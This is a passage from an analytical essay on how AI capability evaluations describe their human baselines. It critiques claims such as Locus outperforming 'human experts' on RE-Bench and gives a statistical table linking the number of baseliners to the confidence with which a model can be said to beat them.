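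They then compared the difficulties with human times for METR's original 170 tasks. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the fit explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. If a task of difficulty 0 takes people 30 minutes, a task of difficulty 2 should take 30 × 2.26² minutes, or about two and a half hours. The formula can therefore estimate human times for tasks from other benchmarks that nobody has timed.

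Those times are still for the kind of person METR used, who has relevant knowledge but no familiarity with the particular task. When the researchers apply the formula to GDPval, they estimate how long such a person might take, which could be quite different from the time GDPval's more experienced professionals need. The method also assumes that tasks that are hard for models take people a long time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* suggests a reason to doubt this. A task that needs a lot of routine code and one that needs a single clever idea could take a person equally long, but a model would presumably find the first much easier.

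Language models' estimates of human time are useful for following trends cheaply. The WeirdML result can honestly be described as "the time that language models estimate a median AI researcher would need". Shortening this to "human time" suggests that people were timed doing the tasks.

### Published claims and what supports them

In November 2025, Intology (2025), a company that builds AI research agents, introduced Locus as "the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI R&D". It based the claim on RE-Bench. Intology said the benchmark's tasks would typically take experts such as "top ML PhDs and frontier lab researchers" several days, while Kwa and colleagues describe them as meant to take about eight hours. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, RE-Bench's baseliners could use language models.

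"AI R&D" is much too broad for this evidence, because a handful of engineering tasks doesn't include choosing what to research. The announcement supports something like "Locus scored higher than the human baseline on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, when given the same resources". To make a stronger claim, a reader would need to know how many people attempted each task and whether Locus beat their average or their best.

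A later claim about Locus uses "human" to describe a published model. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports the system's results on PostTrainBench, which measures how much an AI system can improve an existing open model. Locus scored 44.7%, ahead of every other agent, and with more computing it trained models that "collectively" beat the "official human instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B release". A company's team made that release to be useful for many purposes rather than to score well on these benchmarks, and the comparison didn't directly measure anyone's research ability. "Collectively" also seems to mean that several of Locus's models together beat the company's one model. A fair version would be "models that Locus trained with extra computing together outscored the official release of Qwen3-1.7B on these benchmarks".

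*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tests whether models can identify missing details that are needed to implement a research idea. Its results table has a "Human Expert" row, while the text refers to "researchers who have machine learning experience" and, later, to "experienced researchers". The first description requires much less experience than the second and would fit both a second-year student and a professor.

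The researchers draw two conclusions from the comparison, and the vague label affects them differently. The first is that people were much better than models at locating the defects in a sample of 100 records. This holds whoever the people were, and if they were beginners, the models are even further behind real experts. The second is that the task is hard "even for experienced researchers", because people were far from perfect. This conclusion depends on the people being skilled, since beginners might score badly on an easy task. The description supports the claim that researchers with machine learning experience found the defects more reliably than the models did, but still missed some.

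TasteVal's full title includes the phrase "Against Human Experts". Jaffe and Sherburn have better grounds for it because they recruited people with relevant research experience, although they don't disclose how senior those people were. Their evidence supports a fairly strong claim: "On seven research tasks, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing, on average, as the best of at least two researchers with experience of the subject." PaperBench could replace "top ML PhDs" with "machine learning doctoral students and graduates who passed a technical test and chose papers they felt able to replicate".

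### From "the people we hired" to "the best in the field"

The number of people also limits how strong a claim can be. Suppose a model beats all *n* people who attempted a task, and they were a random sample of some population. If the model were better than only a share *p* of that population, it would beat all *n* people with probability *p*ⁿ. That probability is at least 5% only if *p* is at least 0.05^(1/*n*), so an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model beats at least that share of the population.

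| People attempting the task, all beaten by the model | Share of the population the model beats, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | At least 22% |
| 3 | At least 37% |
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |

A model that beats both people hired for a task has not been shown to beat most researchers at it. Showing that with 95% confidence takes at least five people, all of whom lose to the model, and showing that the model is in the top 5% takes at least 59. The real uncertainty is larger because hired baseliners are not a random sample of researchers. Results on many tasks, as in GDPval, help support a claim about average performance but not a claim about any single task.

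The wording that a paper can use depends on who the people were as well as how many took part.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The people we hired" | Number, qualifications, method of recruitment and working conditions |
| "Researchers who work on this problem" | The same, plus evidence that each person recently worked on the problem, such as papers, projects or a relevant trial task |
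| "Most machine learning researchers" | A defined population, a sample that resembles it, counts of people who refused or dropped out, and at least five people per task |
| "The best in the field" | A public record or a contest that many strong teams took seriously, with similar tools and a stated difference in time |

"Researchers who work on this problem" is probably the most useful wording for forecasts about automation. An evaluator can justify it with a small group of baseliners, provided the paper doesn't generalise to the whole field.

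Replacing "expert" with "human" doesn't make a claim more modest. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults, so beating a few hired engineers at training a model would be a poor basis for calling a system "human-level" in that paper's sense.

### What small teams can reasonably do

Many evaluators can't afford large panels. At TasteVal's prices, five people on each of its eight tasks would cost about $365,000, and 59 people on a single task would cost over $500,000. University groups can't reasonably be expected to pay this, and requiring a large panel for publication would leave most human baselines to the AI companies.

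A small team can still use a weaker word than "expert" at no extra cost. It can also leave out the human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts this if the developer explains why a baseline was infeasible or uninformative, ideally with an estimate of the cost, and offers another point of comparison, such as a stronger model's score or a specialist panel's judgment of what score would be worrying. The standard's developers point out that if models are compared only with other models, readers may stop noticing how capable all of them have become as the comparison models improve.

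Privacy is a harder objection. If 24 people come from a few well-known organisations, a table listing each person's employer, specialty, years of experience and score could let colleagues work out who did worst. Researchers at frontier labs might then refuse to take part, and evaluators would lose some of the people they most need. Publishing counts and ranges instead, as in the standard's imaginary panel of 15, avoids most of this, though even ranges can identify someone in a very small group. The standard already suggests that developers show dangerous technical details to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report, and evaluators could do the same with personal details.

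Some evaluators would also argue that a rough baseline is better than none, and it seems right to publish one. A benchmark score of 60% means little by itself, and the Gemini example shows how much even an imperfect human comparison can add. But other people will reuse the numbers without the caveats, as happened with the virologists' scores. Describing the baseliners in the label would help, because people copy the label. On a chart, "best of two hired researchers" takes up only a little more space than "human expert".
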